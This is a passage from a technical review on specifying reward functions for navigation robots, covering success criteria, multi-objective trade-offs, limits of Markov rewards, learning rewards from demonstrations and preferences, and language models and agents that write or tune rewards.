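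The radius is also a guess about what the speaker wants. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) gives 3 metres as the typical value for robots that follow written instructions. *OpenFrontier* (2026) describes a rule for robots that search for an object, which requires the robot to be within 1 metre of any object of the right kind and able to see it from there by turning or tilting its camera. In *Ask to Evolve* (2026), a robot looking for a bookcase with diamond-shaped compartments found the right one and stopped 0.73 metres from the reference target. The run counted as a failure because the GOAT-Bench benchmark required the robot to be within 0.25 metres.

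*ObjectNav Revisited* (2020), a set of recommendations for testing object search, explains that distance matters because a robot usually looks for an object in order to do something with it, so it should stop close enough to begin. The right distance depends on the task. Three metres is close enough to ask a person whether they need help, but too far to pick up a cup.

The choice of success rule can change who appears better at the task. In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let general-purpose AI models steer a simulated robot using a camera view and a few basic movements, and had one person do the same tasks in the same way. In one set of 100 object searches, the person succeeded in 71 and GPT-6 Astra in 66 under a 1-metre rule. When the researchers also counted runs that ended with the target in view, the person succeeded in 85 and the model in 89. The 1-metre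 rule measures distance from viewpoints marked in advance, so a robot can fail because it is looking at the right object from the other side. The researchers acknowledge that seeing an object is not always enough either.

Some instructions don't specify a single destination. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) gives examples such as "Please pass me the cup" in a room with several cups, a request about "the most beautiful painting", and a lamp "to the left of the desk", where "left" depends on where the speaker is standing. In *IntentionNav* (2026), a person says, "I need to rinse these ingredients." Several kinds of object could fit this request, so the robot must look at the room to work out where to go.

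In *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined ambiguity in the instructions for 100 successful and 100 failed runs by an existing navigation system. They had three AI models compare each instruction with pictures from the correct route. On average, the models judged the instruction ambiguous about the route in 48% of the failed runs and 23% of the successful ones. Ambiguity about where to stop was also more common in failed runs, by about 18 percentage points. The researchers conclude that ambiguity directly increases the chance of failure, but the comparison cannot establish this because a long route, for example, may be both harder to describe and harder to follow.

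One remedy is to mark the target's position in the robot's camera image with a red dot. The robot succeeded in 72.8% of runs when the dot was in exactly the right place, but in only 50.6% when the dot was off by 2 metres on average. The share of runs in which the robot came close enough to the goal at some point fell much less, from 76.6% to 71.5%. The robot still usually reached the right area, but it often stopped in the wrong place. A designer who guesses the destination on the speaker's behalf can cause the same error.

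A robot can also ask what a speaker means. The robot in *Ask to Evolve* asked whether a wooden door was the one the speaker meant, and *ProCompNav* (2026) uses yes-or-no questions to tell similar objects apart. But if the reward function already specifies one destination, asking only adds step costs.

### Weights that nobody agreed to

Even if an instruction is clear, people may disagree about how the robot should carry it out. Suppose a hospital robot can take any of three routes to bring supplies to a nurse at night. For each route, the table gives the minutes of delay for the nurse and the minutes of noise for sleeping patients.

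| Route | Delay | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Through the ward | 0 | 10 |
| Side corridor | 4 | 4 |
| Round the outside | 10 | 0 |

A designer who wants a single reward has to choose a weight w for delay, which leaves 1 − w for noise. The total costs are then 10(1 − w) for the ward, 4 for the side corridor and 10w for the outside route. The side corridor is best if w is between 0.4 and 0.6. The designer might raise w from 0.55 to 0.65 because training goes better, and the robot would then drive past the patients' beds every night without the nurse or the patients having had any say.

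Sometimes no weight gives the result that people would settle on. Suppose the side corridor takes 6 minutes from each side instead of 4, so its total cost is 6 at every w. At w = 0.5, the other routes each have a total cost of 5, and at any other w one of them costs less than 5. The side corridor is therefore never best, although the nurse and the patients might well choose it as a compromise. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a well-known limitation of weighted sums.

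A robot could choose between the ward and the outside route by tossing a coin each night. Each side would then lose 5 minutes on average, which is better than 6. But the patients would have 10 minutes of noise on half the nights, and they may prefer 6 minutes every night. A weighted sum of averages cannot represent that preference.

Vamplew and colleagues argue that the engineers who build a system are often the wrong people to choose its trade-offs, since they may be neither ethicists nor lawyers and may not be responsible for how others use it. They propose keeping a separate reward for each objective and training a set of policies that cover the possible trade-offs. The people responsible then pick a policy, review the results and switch if necessary, often without retraining. In the hospital, they would choose from the table of routes instead of receiving a robot with w already set. This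 makes the choice visible, but it doesn't settle who should make it or what to do if those people disagree.

### The reward hypothesis

Many researchers assume that if a task is clear and everyone agrees on it, some reward function must express it. Richard Sutton stated this in 2004 as the reward hypothesis: "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives.

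Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, test this for Markov rewards. They first ask what a task is. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" is one answer, but it picks out only the best behaviour. In Russell and Norvig's grid, it doesn't say whether driving straight into the trap is worse than staying at the start for ever. Abel and colleagues therefore consider three more general kinds of task:

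- A set of acceptable policies. Every policy in the set must have the same return, and every other policy a lower one. For example, a robot may patrol a building clockwise or anticlockwise.
- An ordering of policies. Some are excellent, some are tolerable and some are bad, and the returns must follow that order. The designer can leave some pairs unranked.
- An ordering of trajectories, which are particular runs of a fixed length. The paper's example is to reach the goal safely in under 30 steps, or else get to a subgoal in under 20.

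For each kind, they prove that there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward works.

In a known environment, a linear program can find a suitable reward for a set of acceptable policies, if one exists. Each policy visits each state a certain number of times on average, with later visits discounted. Its return is the sum of these visit counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state. The program looks for rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same return, and give every other policy that differs from one of them by a single action a return at least slightly lower. Computers can solve linear programs efficiently. If this one has no solution, the task has no Markov reward.

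Abel and colleagues estimated how often a task has no Markov reward by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward. The share of sets that did have one fell as the policies in the set became less alike. A task can also have a suitable reward in each of two buildings but no single reward that works in both.

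### Two corridors

For example, a robot might pass through two corridors in a row. People will accept it keeping left in both or right in both, but not switching sides. In each corridor, both sides take the same time, and the robot's state records which corridor it is in but not which side it used earlier.

Let a_L and a_R be the total reward for keeping left or right in the first corridor, and b_L and b_R the same for the second, with any discounting included. The four policies have these returns:

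left, left: a_L + b_L

right, right: a_R + b_R

left, right: a_L + b_R

right, left: a_R + b_L

The first two returns add up to a_L + a_R + b_L + b_R, and so do the last two. Suppose both acceptable policies have the highest possible return, M. Then the returns of the two switching policies also add up to 2M, and since neither can be above M, both must equal M. Switching sides, which the designer wanted to rule out, therefore earns the same return as keeping to one side.

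The same sums show that a designer cannot rank both acceptable policies above both switching ones, even if the acceptable policies may differ in value. If each acceptable policy had a higher value than each switching one, the acceptable pair would also have a larger sum, which contradicts those sums. This rules out the ordering whether the task is defined over policies or over individual runs.

More generally, if two policies are both optimal, each takes one of the best available actions in every state it reaches. So a robot that follows one policy in some of the states both reach and the other policy in the rest is also optimal. Abel and colleagues' version has two states and requires a different action in each. This is the corridor task with "left" and "right" swapped in one corridor. They mention a similar task in an open grid, where the robot may go in any direction as long as it never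 changes direction.

A designer can avoid the problem by giving up the robot's freedom to choose a side. A reward of 1 for keeping left in each corridor makes "left, left" the only best policy, much as the keep-left penalties for robots among pedestrians do. But the robot then has to keep left even when a trolley blocks that side of both corridors.

### Adding memory

The reward could penalize switching sides if the state recorded which side the robot used in the first corridor. The entrance to the second corridor would then be two states, "arrived on the left" and "arrived on the right", and the reward would be Markov again. A reward of −1 for changing sides and 0 for everything else would give both acceptable policies a return of 0 and both switching policies a return of −1.

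A reward machine, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, is an organised way to do this. It is a small set of modes with rules for which events switch the machine from one mode to another, and the reward at each step depends on the current mode. The corridor task needs three modes: no side chosen yet, left and right. If the robot keeps left in the first corridor, the machine switches to the "left" mode, in which keeping right brings a penalty. The learning program receives the current mode along with the robot's position.

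Each yes-or-no fact that a robot has to remember doubles the number of states, so ten facts multiply it by 1,024. To tell whether a robot is jumping a queue of five people, the state may have to distinguish 120 possible orders of arrival. A robot that learns a separate value for each state needs experience in every one. A neural network can apply some of what it learns in one state to others, but it still needs examples. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on a robot's whole history are a reasonable target for learning.

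The robot also has to observe what it should remember. If it cannot tell from its camera images who joined a queue first, adding the order of arrival to the state definition doesn't help. And the designer has to know in advance which part of the past matters.

### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, look at three kinds of task that people often want robots to do. They require a reward to rank all policies correctly, not only the best one. They note that for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, there is a Markov reward that makes it optimal. But a learning program seldom finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies the program might produce.

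#### Several objectives

A single Markov reward can express a task that combines several rewards only if the task is equivalent to maximizing a weighted sum of them. This excludes a "safety first" rule, under which time matters only between policies with exactly the same collision rate. Suppose the step cost is 0.01 and the collision penalty is 1,000. A policy that saves 10 steps but adds a collision risk of 1 in 20,000 gains 0.10 and loses 0.05, so it ranks higher than the safer one. If the penalty is raised to 10,000, a policy that saves 10 steps but adds a risk of 1 in 200,000 still ranks higher. This is consistent with Massiani and colleagues' proof that a finite penalty can be enough, because their result concerns only the best policy, not the order of the rest.

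A weighted sum also cannot express a rule of helping whoever is worst off. If a robot serves two wards and should maximise the number of deliveries to the ward that gets fewer, its next trip may depend on how many deliveries each ward has had so far. The robot's position doesn't contain that information. A weighted sum cannot express a hard limit on collisions either, except in trivial cases, such as when every policy already meets the limit.

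Skalse and Abate compare their result to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. In Harsanyi's theorem, a group and each of its members rank gambles by average value. If the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is, the group's values must be a weighted sum of the members' values. The theorem gives designers a reason to use weighted sums, but it doesn't determine the weights.

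#### Risk

A robot can bring medicine by one of two routes. One always takes 10 minutes. The other takes 5 or 14 minutes with equal probability, for an average of 9.5. Both a step cost and discounting favour the second route, but the staff may prefer a delivery they can plan around. If the harm grows with the square of the delivery time, the reliable route does less harm on average, 100 units compared with 110.5.

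Skalse and Abate prove that a designer can't get this result by replacing one Markov reward with another. If two Markov rewards with the same discount factor of at least 0.5 rank every conceivable sequence of states and actions in the same order, then the return under one is the return under the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. Neither the multiplication nor the addition affects how the robot weighs a gamble. The usual formulas for risk aversion instead make each extra unit of return matter less than the last.

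A Markov reward can express the squared delay if the state includes a clock. The robot loses 1 in the first minute, 3 in the second, 5 in the third and so on, which adds up to 100 after ten minutes. The theorem still holds because it covers every conceivable sequence, including ones in which the clock runs backwards. Skalse and Abate accept that Markov rewards can express more objectives when only some sequences can occur, but object that the designer then needs detailed knowledge of the environment.

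#### What the robot could do

The third kind of task, which Skalse and Abate call modal, depends on what the robot could do, whether or not it does it. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". A robot that drives off a high kerb may break this rule even if it never needs to go back. An ordinary reward depends only on what happens, so the designer has to translate the rule into a list of places to avoid.

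In any one building, the designer can make this work by finding every state from which the robot cannot return and attaching a penalty to each. But the list of these states changes if a door locks from the other side or someone removes a ramp. Skalse and Abate prove that no single ordinary reward can express such a task in every environment, unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. They argue that working out the list by hand defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is meant to work in environments the designer doesn't know.

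The side-effect penalties of Krakovna and colleagues and of Turner and colleagues are modal in this sense, since they measure what the robot can still reach or achieve. These methods estimate these possibilities during learning instead of relying on a fixed list. Other specialised programs handle safety-first rules, limits and some kinds of risk aversion. Reinforcement learning can therefore solve many of these tasks, but not by maximising one fixed Markov reward.

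### When one reward is enough

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton make a broader claim than the reward hypothesis. They propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They argue that a simple reward in a rich environment can require complex behaviour. For example, an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects might have to learn about tides, use tools and persuade people to help. They also say that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. They consider a general method for maximising reward better than separate methods for special cases.

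Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, return to Sutton's original statement and work out exactly when it is true. They describe a goal as a ranking of possible histories, and of gambles between them. Four of their conditions are the standard ones for rational choice, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s:

- Completeness: for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
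- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, a gamble between A and C is better than the same gamble between B and C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

A ranking that meets these four conditions always has a reward function, but it may depend on the whole history. Each history has a utility, u, and the reward for a step is the amount by which that step raises it. For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition. Let A and B be two possible continuations after the same first step. Then

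u(step, then A) − u(step, then B) = γ(step) × (u(A) − u(B))

The discount γ(step) may differ from step to step but always lies between 0 and 1, so the first step can weaken or remove the preference between A and B but cannot reverse it. A suitable Markov reward exists if and only if all five conditions hold. The researchers have also published a computer-checkable version of the proof.

The corridor task breaks the fifth condition. People prefer that the robot keep to the same side in the second corridor as it did in the first. The first step can therefore reverse their preference for the second, so no value of γ satisfies the condition. Bowling and colleagues note that Abel and others later repaired this type of case by adding to the state. Bowling and colleagues are less troubled by another of Abel and colleagues' examples, in which two policies differ only in a state that the robot never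 reaches. Both policies lead to the same events, so there is nothing for a reward to distinguish.

A limit on the average collision rate breaks the independence condition. Suppose the limit is 1%, and the collision rate is zero on the slow route and 2% on the fast one. The slow route is better because the fast one exceeds the limit. But a robot that takes each route half the time averages 1%, which is within the limit, and is quicker than one that always takes the slow route. Replacing half of the slow trips with fast ones is therefore an improvement, even though the fast route is worse by itself.

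Some people may reject completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be ranked or judged equal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to rule out goals that cannot be compared or measured on a common scale. Suppose a household robot has to decide whether to enter a bedroom where someone may have fallen. Residents may feel that privacy and safety both matter, without being able to say that one outweighs the other or that they are equal. A reward function would still rank the two options or score them equally.

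Vamplew and colleagues reply to *Reward is enough* that a single reward is a special case of several rewards, so methods for several objectives are more general. They also warn that whatever would make an agent devoted to collecting pebbles capable could also make it dangerous. Their most practical point is that even if a squirrel's behaviour maximises some reward for survival, knowing this doesn't tell an engineer how to write a reward that makes a robot behave like a squirrel.

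Bowling and colleagues' result supports the older hypothesis for people whose preferences meet the five conditions. But Vamplew and colleagues' point about design still applies to these people, because a suitable reward may exist without anyone knowing what it is. Using a separate reward for each objective doesn't remove this problem, because someone still has to list the objectives and specify how to choose between them.

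### Which problem matters more in practice

None of these studies counts how many real failures come from tasks that a reward cannot express and how many from designers who don't know what to write. Most failures in published navigation systems seem to be of the second kind, where the designer left something out or chose a poor number. Knox and colleagues found that seven of nine driving rewards ranked a crash above staying parked, and a larger collision penalty would have corrected the order. The penalties missing in the cases of the broken vase and the people delayed at a doorway can also be written as Markov rewards if the state includes the vase and the people.

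Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, suggests that research can understate this problem because most researchers test their methods on established benchmarks that come with a reward function, so they never have to write one. In a real application, Roy argues, how designers specify the reward becomes a major factor in whether the project succeeds.

Abel and colleagues' experiments show that inexpressible tasks are not rare among tasks drawn at random, but people don't choose tasks at random. When a real task depends on the past, a designer can often add the missing information to the robot's state, such as a clock, a remembered side or an order of arrival. The limits of rewards are more serious for safety-first rules, caps on average risk and rules about what the robot must remain able to do in unfamiliar buildings. People do want robots to follow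 such rules, so designers have good reason to use specialised methods for them instead of adjusting R and c.

No such method can determine whether a look from the kitchen doorway is enough, or how many minutes of a nurse's time are worth a minute of a patient's sleep. For most navigation robots, finding out what people want is probably a bigger problem than finding a reward that expresses it.

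## Learning the reward from people and language models

A designer who doesn't know how much to penalize a robot for each second of delay, or each second spent crowding someone, can try to infer both penalties from how people behave or the choices they make. A language model can also propose them. In each case, the robot trains on the resulting reward function in the usual way.

### Demonstrations

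Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain recorded behaviour, called demonstrations, but many rewards can explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero at every step fits any recording, because it makes all routes equally good.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to choose among the candidates. They describe each path by its features, such as its length and number of left turns. Each feature has a weight, and the return of a path is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. The probability that a person takes a path is then

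P(path) = e^(return of the path) ÷ Z

Z is the sum of e^(return) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal returns are equally likely, and a path whose return is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely. Of the many probability distributions that match the average features of the demonstrations, this one has the highest entropy, so it adds the fewest assumptions beyond those averages.

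The program starts with arbitrary weights, works out which paths they predict, and adjusts them:

change in a weight = learning rate × (average in the demonstrations − average predicted)

Suppose people spend an average of 1 second per trip close to somebody, and the current weights predict 3 seconds. The weight on closeness then falls, which makes close passes less likely. The weights stop changing when the predicted averages match the observed ones.

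The method comes from research on taxi routes. Ziebart and colleagues recorded 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, over more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 features covering road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. They fitted a weight for each feature using a fifth of the usable trips, then tested the weights on the other 7,403. The most probable route under the learned weights shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route on average, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route. The program also learned a fixed step cost from the drivers' behaviour, equivalent to 1.4 seconds of driving for each new road segment.

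Researchers soon applied the idea to walking. In *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009) learned the costs that explain where people walk, so that a robot could balance its travel time against the disruption it causes. In *Learning to Navigate Through Crowded Environments*, Henry, Vollmer and colleagues (2010) trained a planner on example paths in a crowd simulator. The planner joined the flow of people in a crowd and took the shortest path when nobody was around.

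In *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues extended the formula to the joint paths of everyone in an encounter, including which side each person passes on. People rated the resulting paths as more human-like than those of other methods. The researchers point out that people may not want a robot to move like a pedestrian, so an operator can instead teach it by remote control. Their model assumes that everybody cooperates, which is reasonable in an office but not in an evacuation.

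#### A doorway

*Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kathuria, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a robot and a person who meet at a narrow door. A neural network takes an overhead view, both of their recent paths, the person's speed and heading, and the robot's goal. It produces a map of rewards for the area around the door. The robot plans a path through the map's high-reward cells and updates it every 0.2 seconds.

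The researchers had only 15 demonstrations, so they added copies that started from nearby positions. They marked the places where the demonstrator had paused, because a path on a grid doesn't otherwise show waiting. They also added a training term that keeps the rewards of neighbouring cells similar, since isolated peaks in the reward had trapped the robot.

They tested the robot in simulation at the same door, with 13 new combinations of starting points and goals and five runs of each. The simulated person never backed off.

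- An ordinary collision-avoidance planner got stuck face to face with the person in 10 of the 13 cases.
- The same planner with a rule to retreat to its starting point after a deadlock succeeded about 82% of the time.
- Inverse reinforcement learning without the smoothing term also succeeded about 82% of the time.
- The full method succeeded about 92% of the time.

In the cases that led to deadlock, the robot took about 30 seconds longer with the retreat rule than with the learned rewards, and the person took about 20 seconds longer. With the learned rewards, the robot waited to one side before it and the person could block each other, although nobody had written a reward for doing so.

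#### Where demonstrations fall short

Kathuria and colleagues say their method relies heavily on good demonstrations, and that the quality of a demonstration is hard to quantify and varies between tasks. Most earlier methods also depend on features that a designer chose. If those features do not include whether the robot is blocking a dropped kerb, the method cannot learn a weight for it, however many demonstrations it is given.

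Another weakness is the assumption that everyone shares the same weights. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* (Chandra, Karnan and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on recordings from a busy campus crossing with pedestrians, bicycles and scooters. A method that learned separate weights for each person predicted their movements more than twice as well as one with shared weights. The study covers only prediction, so it doesn't show how a robot should balance the interests of people whose weights differ.

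The method also takes a lot of computation because the program has to solve the reinforcement learning problem again each time it revises the reward (*Trajectory Learning with Graph Representations for Social Robot Navigation*, 2026).

### Comparisons

It can be easier to say which of two runs is better than to demonstrate a good one. The usual model of such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If A and B are two runs, then

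P(A preferred to B) = e^(return of A) ÷ (e^(return of A) + e^(return of B))

This is the taxi formula with only two paths. The probability of choosing A is 50% when the returns are equal and 73% when A's return is higher by 1.

Suppose a designer wants to know how a person weighs time against crowding. Let c be the step cost and k the extra cost of a step spent too close to someone. The person watches pairs of runs that all reach the goal. In each pair, one run goes straight and the other takes a 20-step detour to avoid people.

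- When the direct run has three close steps, the person prefers the detour 73% of the time. The detour's return must be higher by about 1, so 3k − 20c = 1.
- When the direct run has one close step, the person prefers the direct run 73% of the time, so 20c − k = 1.

Adding the two equations gives 2k = 2, so k = 1 and c = 0.1. For this person, one close step is as bad as ten ordinary steps. The designer can divide both numbers by ten to get a step cost of 0.01 and a discomfort penalty of 0.1, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

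The overall size of k and c measures how consistently the person chooses. Someone who chose the same way 95% of the time would have k = 2.9 and c = 0.29, with the ratio unchanged. If a person always chose the same way, their choices would show only that the ratio lies between 6.7 and 20.

The designer can't estimate the goal reward R from these comparisons, because both runs in each pair earn it and it cancels out. To estimate R or the collision penalty, the designer has to include runs that fail.

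#### Comparisons in navigation research

In practice, researchers usually replace k and c with a neural network that gives every step a reward, and adjust it until the formula matches the recorded choices. Many keep a hand-written reward as well. The study in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025), which asks whether people express different preferences in virtual reality and on a flat screen, has a core reward with the familiar goal reward and time penalty. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the sum

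task reward + λ × reward learned from people

People in that study preferred shorter, smoother paths with more clearance from obstacles. The robot trained on the sum reached its goal without a collision in 77.5% of runs. It took shorter paths and succeeded more often than one trained on the task reward alone, but someone still has to choose λ.

*HALO* (2025) asks people about the robot's camera view rather than about pairs of runs. It poses five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot can turn left or is in immediate danger, and learns a reward for each possible command from the answers.

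Comparisons take people's time, so some researchers generate them automatically. *SPLC* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses rules to label 2,000 pairs of 15-step segments from a simulated crowd. A segment without a collision beats one with a collision. If both or neither have a collision, the one with more progress towards the goal wins. Time spent dangerously close to people only affects the label's confidence, which it can lower from 0.70 to about 0.62. It never reverses a choice based on progress, even if the winner got just one centimetre further by passing dangerously close to people.

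The researchers used the resulting reward to train robots with three programs that learn from a fixed set of recorded steps. The table gives success rates over 500 tests.

| Learning program | Hand-written reward | Reward from people's labels | Reward from rule-made labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 93.4% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| CQL | 36.4% | 82.6% | 95.4% |
| TD3BC | 82.4% | 62.2% | 90.6% |

The rule-made labels did best each time, although with IQL the lead over the hand-written reward is only six runs. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results from people's labels to subjective judgements. They also conclude that their reward captures social norms better, but their figures don't show this. They measured success, collisions, time-outs and travel time, and the labelling rules directly favour success and avoiding collisions. They did not compare distance from people or anyone's opinion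 of the robot.

### Wrong assumptions about the person

Both formulas assume that the person picked the best available option, apart from some random error. The robot therefore needs to know which options the person had. Suppose a nurse leads a robot around the outside of a ward because her badge doesn't open the ward door. A robot that assumes she could have gone through will infer that she wants it to avoid the ward.

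*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studied this kind of error in simulation. It used four 20 × 20 grids with patches of lava and a goal in the corner. The true reward had weights for lava, the goal and each step. The robot knew the goal weight, which was 2, and had to infer the other two from one demonstration, using the same kind of Bayesian calculation as inverse reward design. A simulated person chose the best demonstration from one set of options, but the robot assumed the person had chosen from a different set.

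The researchers then let the robot act on what it had inferred. Regret here is the true return the robot lost by being wrong about the person's options.

| Could the person give the best demonstration? | Options the robot assumed | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too few | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too many | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| No | Too many | 0.228 |
| No | Some missing, some extra | 2.059 |

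The median regret was 0 in every row, and the error sometimes helped by luck. The first two rows mirror each other exactly because swapping the person's options with the robot's assumption turns a case of one kind into a case of the other and reverses the sign of the regret.

The last row is much worse, with an average regret slightly above the whole goal reward and a worst case of 24.7. In one example, the person had only two routes to choose from, both poor, and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot did not know about the other route and believed the person could have taken several shorter routes with less lava. It therefore thought the person had chosen the worst route available, and concluded that the person liked both lava and long routes, when in fact they disliked both.

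Most people assume that a demonstration of how to reach a goal has to end at the goal, which can also mislead the robot. In a fifth grid, the best run under the true reward avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The simulated person did not consider that run and instead demonstrated a long route through lava. The robot wrongly assumed that the person had considered the safe run and rejected it, and its regret was 0.666, a third of the goal reward.

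Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should lean towards assuming the person had many options, since this makes the worst kind of error less likely. They tested only simulated people, mostly with randomly chosen options.

People also misjudge risk. If someone accepts a 20-step detour to avoid a 1% chance of a collision, a program that assumes they judge the risk correctly will infer that they consider a collision at least as bad as 2,000 extra steps. But if they react to a 1% chance as though it were 4%, the true number could be as low as 500. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) addresses this in simulated social navigation with a program that estimates the person's attitude to risk along with the reward.

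### Language models that write rewards

A language model can write the code for a reward function in seconds, but testing it takes far longer because a robot has to train on it first. In *EvoNav*, Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026) try to avoid most of that training with a series of tests that require more computation as weaker candidates improve.

The language model receives a description of the task, the measures of success and a simple starting reward, and writes eight variants. The search then has three stages:

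1. The program scores each variant on recorded runs, ten in each of 100 scenes. Fixed rules rank the runs by success, progress and collisions, and the score is how closely the variant's ranking agrees with theirs. The language model then changes good variants, combines pairs of them or starts afresh. Ten rounds of this require no training and only minutes of computing each.
2. A small network trains on each variant for 8,000 steps. The language model sees the success rate, travel time, path length and two measures of closeness to people, and edits the code to fix the weak points. This happens 16 times.
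3. A full-sized network trains on each variant for 10 million steps, with three more rounds of editing.

The language model can write new reward terms, whereas AutoRL could only change the weights of terms that people had listed. The final rewards penalised closeness much more heavily at very short range, gave more importance to heading straight for the goal as the robot approached it, and penalised straying from the most direct path. A designer following Sutton and Barto would leave out the last of these because it is advice about how to drive.

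The starting reward shows how easily such code can go wrong. It is meant to give 10 for arrival, −20 for a collision and a smaller amount for progress. But the version printed in the paper calculates progress from the robot's distance to its starting point instead of its distance to the goal. A robot that parked 10 metres from its start would receive 20 at every step, twice the reward for arriving. The later tests can correct this kind of error, because the faulty reward would rank the recorded runs badly.

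#### Results

Zhao and colleagues compared the final reward with a hand-written one in a simulated 12 × 12 metre square with up to 20 people. The robot's network and training were the same for both rewards. In one setting, people differed in size and speed and could change destination on the way, while in the other they all had the same size and speed and never changed destination.

| Measure | Hand-written, varied people | EvoNav, varied people | Hand-written, uniform people | EvoNav, uniform people |
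|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 89.4% | 93.2% | 94.0% | 95.6% |
| Collisions | 7.9% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 4.0% |
| Time-outs | 2.8% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Intrusion score | 4.18 | 7.71 | 3.06 | 8.89 |
| Closest approach (m) | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

The robot arrived more often and hit fewer people, but it also got in their way more. Its intrusion score, the share of time it spends where people are about to walk, nearly doubled in one setting and nearly tripled in the other. Eureka and CARD, two earlier methods in which language models write rewards, raised the score by similar amounts. The language model had access to this score in the second and third stages, but the first-stage rules do not use it, and it is secondary in the paper's main comparison. The simulated people did not react to the robot, so they could neither make room for it nor be put off by it.

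Most of the improvement came from tests that needed little computing. With varied people, the reward from the first stage alone gave a success rate of 90.1%, and the second stage raised it to 92.9%. The third stage, which needed more computing, added only 0.3 percentage points. It cut collisions from 5.9% to 4.5%, but time-outs rose from 1.4% to 2.3%. By the paper's estimate, the search cost $4.81 in computing, compared with $18.02 for CARD.

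Success also varied with the choice of language model, from 86.2% to 91.2% across five models in a separate test. All five beat the hand-written reward, but that reward scored only 84.3% in this test, five points below its result in the main comparison.

#### From a sentence to a set of weights

A program can set the weights of reward terms that the robot already has instead of writing a new reward. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) combines a person's stated preference with what the robot's camera shows. When someone had asked the robot to keep its distance and a person came into view, the program set the weight for distance from people to 0.8 or more. In an office, a home kitchen and a supermarket, the real robot kept furthest from people when this preference was active. In the supermarket, another preference made it keep further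 from fragile objects. These tests show that the robot responds to the request, but not whether it stays as far away as the person wanted.

#### Agents that run the training

AI agents can now also do much of the work around the reward. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, distinguishes systems that revise only the reward from systems that also rewrite the robot's program and the training process. In NVIDIA's *How to Train a Cross-Embodiment Robot Navigation Policy with AI Agents* (2026), a tutorial for a four-legged robot, the developer specifies the robot, the scene and the navigation goal. A coding agent then prepares the scene, runs a short trial, starts the training, diagnoses failures and compares the results. A person has to approve the scene, the trial and the version that goes forward. The standard measures include how often the robot reaches its goal, how often it falls over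 and how long it takes. These three don't measure how the robot affects people around it.

Agents can also build the program that decides whether a robot has succeeded. *ENPIRE* (2026) describes a manipulation task in which an agent wrote a visual test for whether a robot had fastened a zip tie. People supplied a few minutes of labelled successes and failures and set targets for accuracy and speed. The agent could study its mistakes but could not train on the test images or change how the score was calculated. This approach suits a zip tie, which is either fastened or not, but it would be harder to label driving as polite or impolite.

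According to *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), another survey, such systems keep or discard an agent's work based on an automatic check, a numerical measure, or the judgment of a person or a vision-language model (a model that takes both images and text). A vision-language model could in principle judge whether a robot has behaved considerately. Kathuria and colleagues plan to use one to rate demonstrations but have not yet tested this.

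### From objectives to weights

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose a procedure that people without training in reinforcement learning could follow. The designer lists everything the task should achieve, then asks why each item matters, and keeps asking until the answers are things people want for their own sake. For a car, "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time", and "drive smoothly" becomes "minimise passenger discomfort". The designer then finds something measurable for each, such as the length of the trip in seconds.

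The next step removes duplicates so that the reward doesn't count the same harm twice. The designer draws a diagram showing which outcomes cause others, and an algorithm picks the lowest-cost set that covers every outcome. An outcome is covered if it is in the set or if all of its direct causes are covered. For example, if hard braking is the only cause of both spilled drinks and passenger complaints, a penalty for hard braking covers both.

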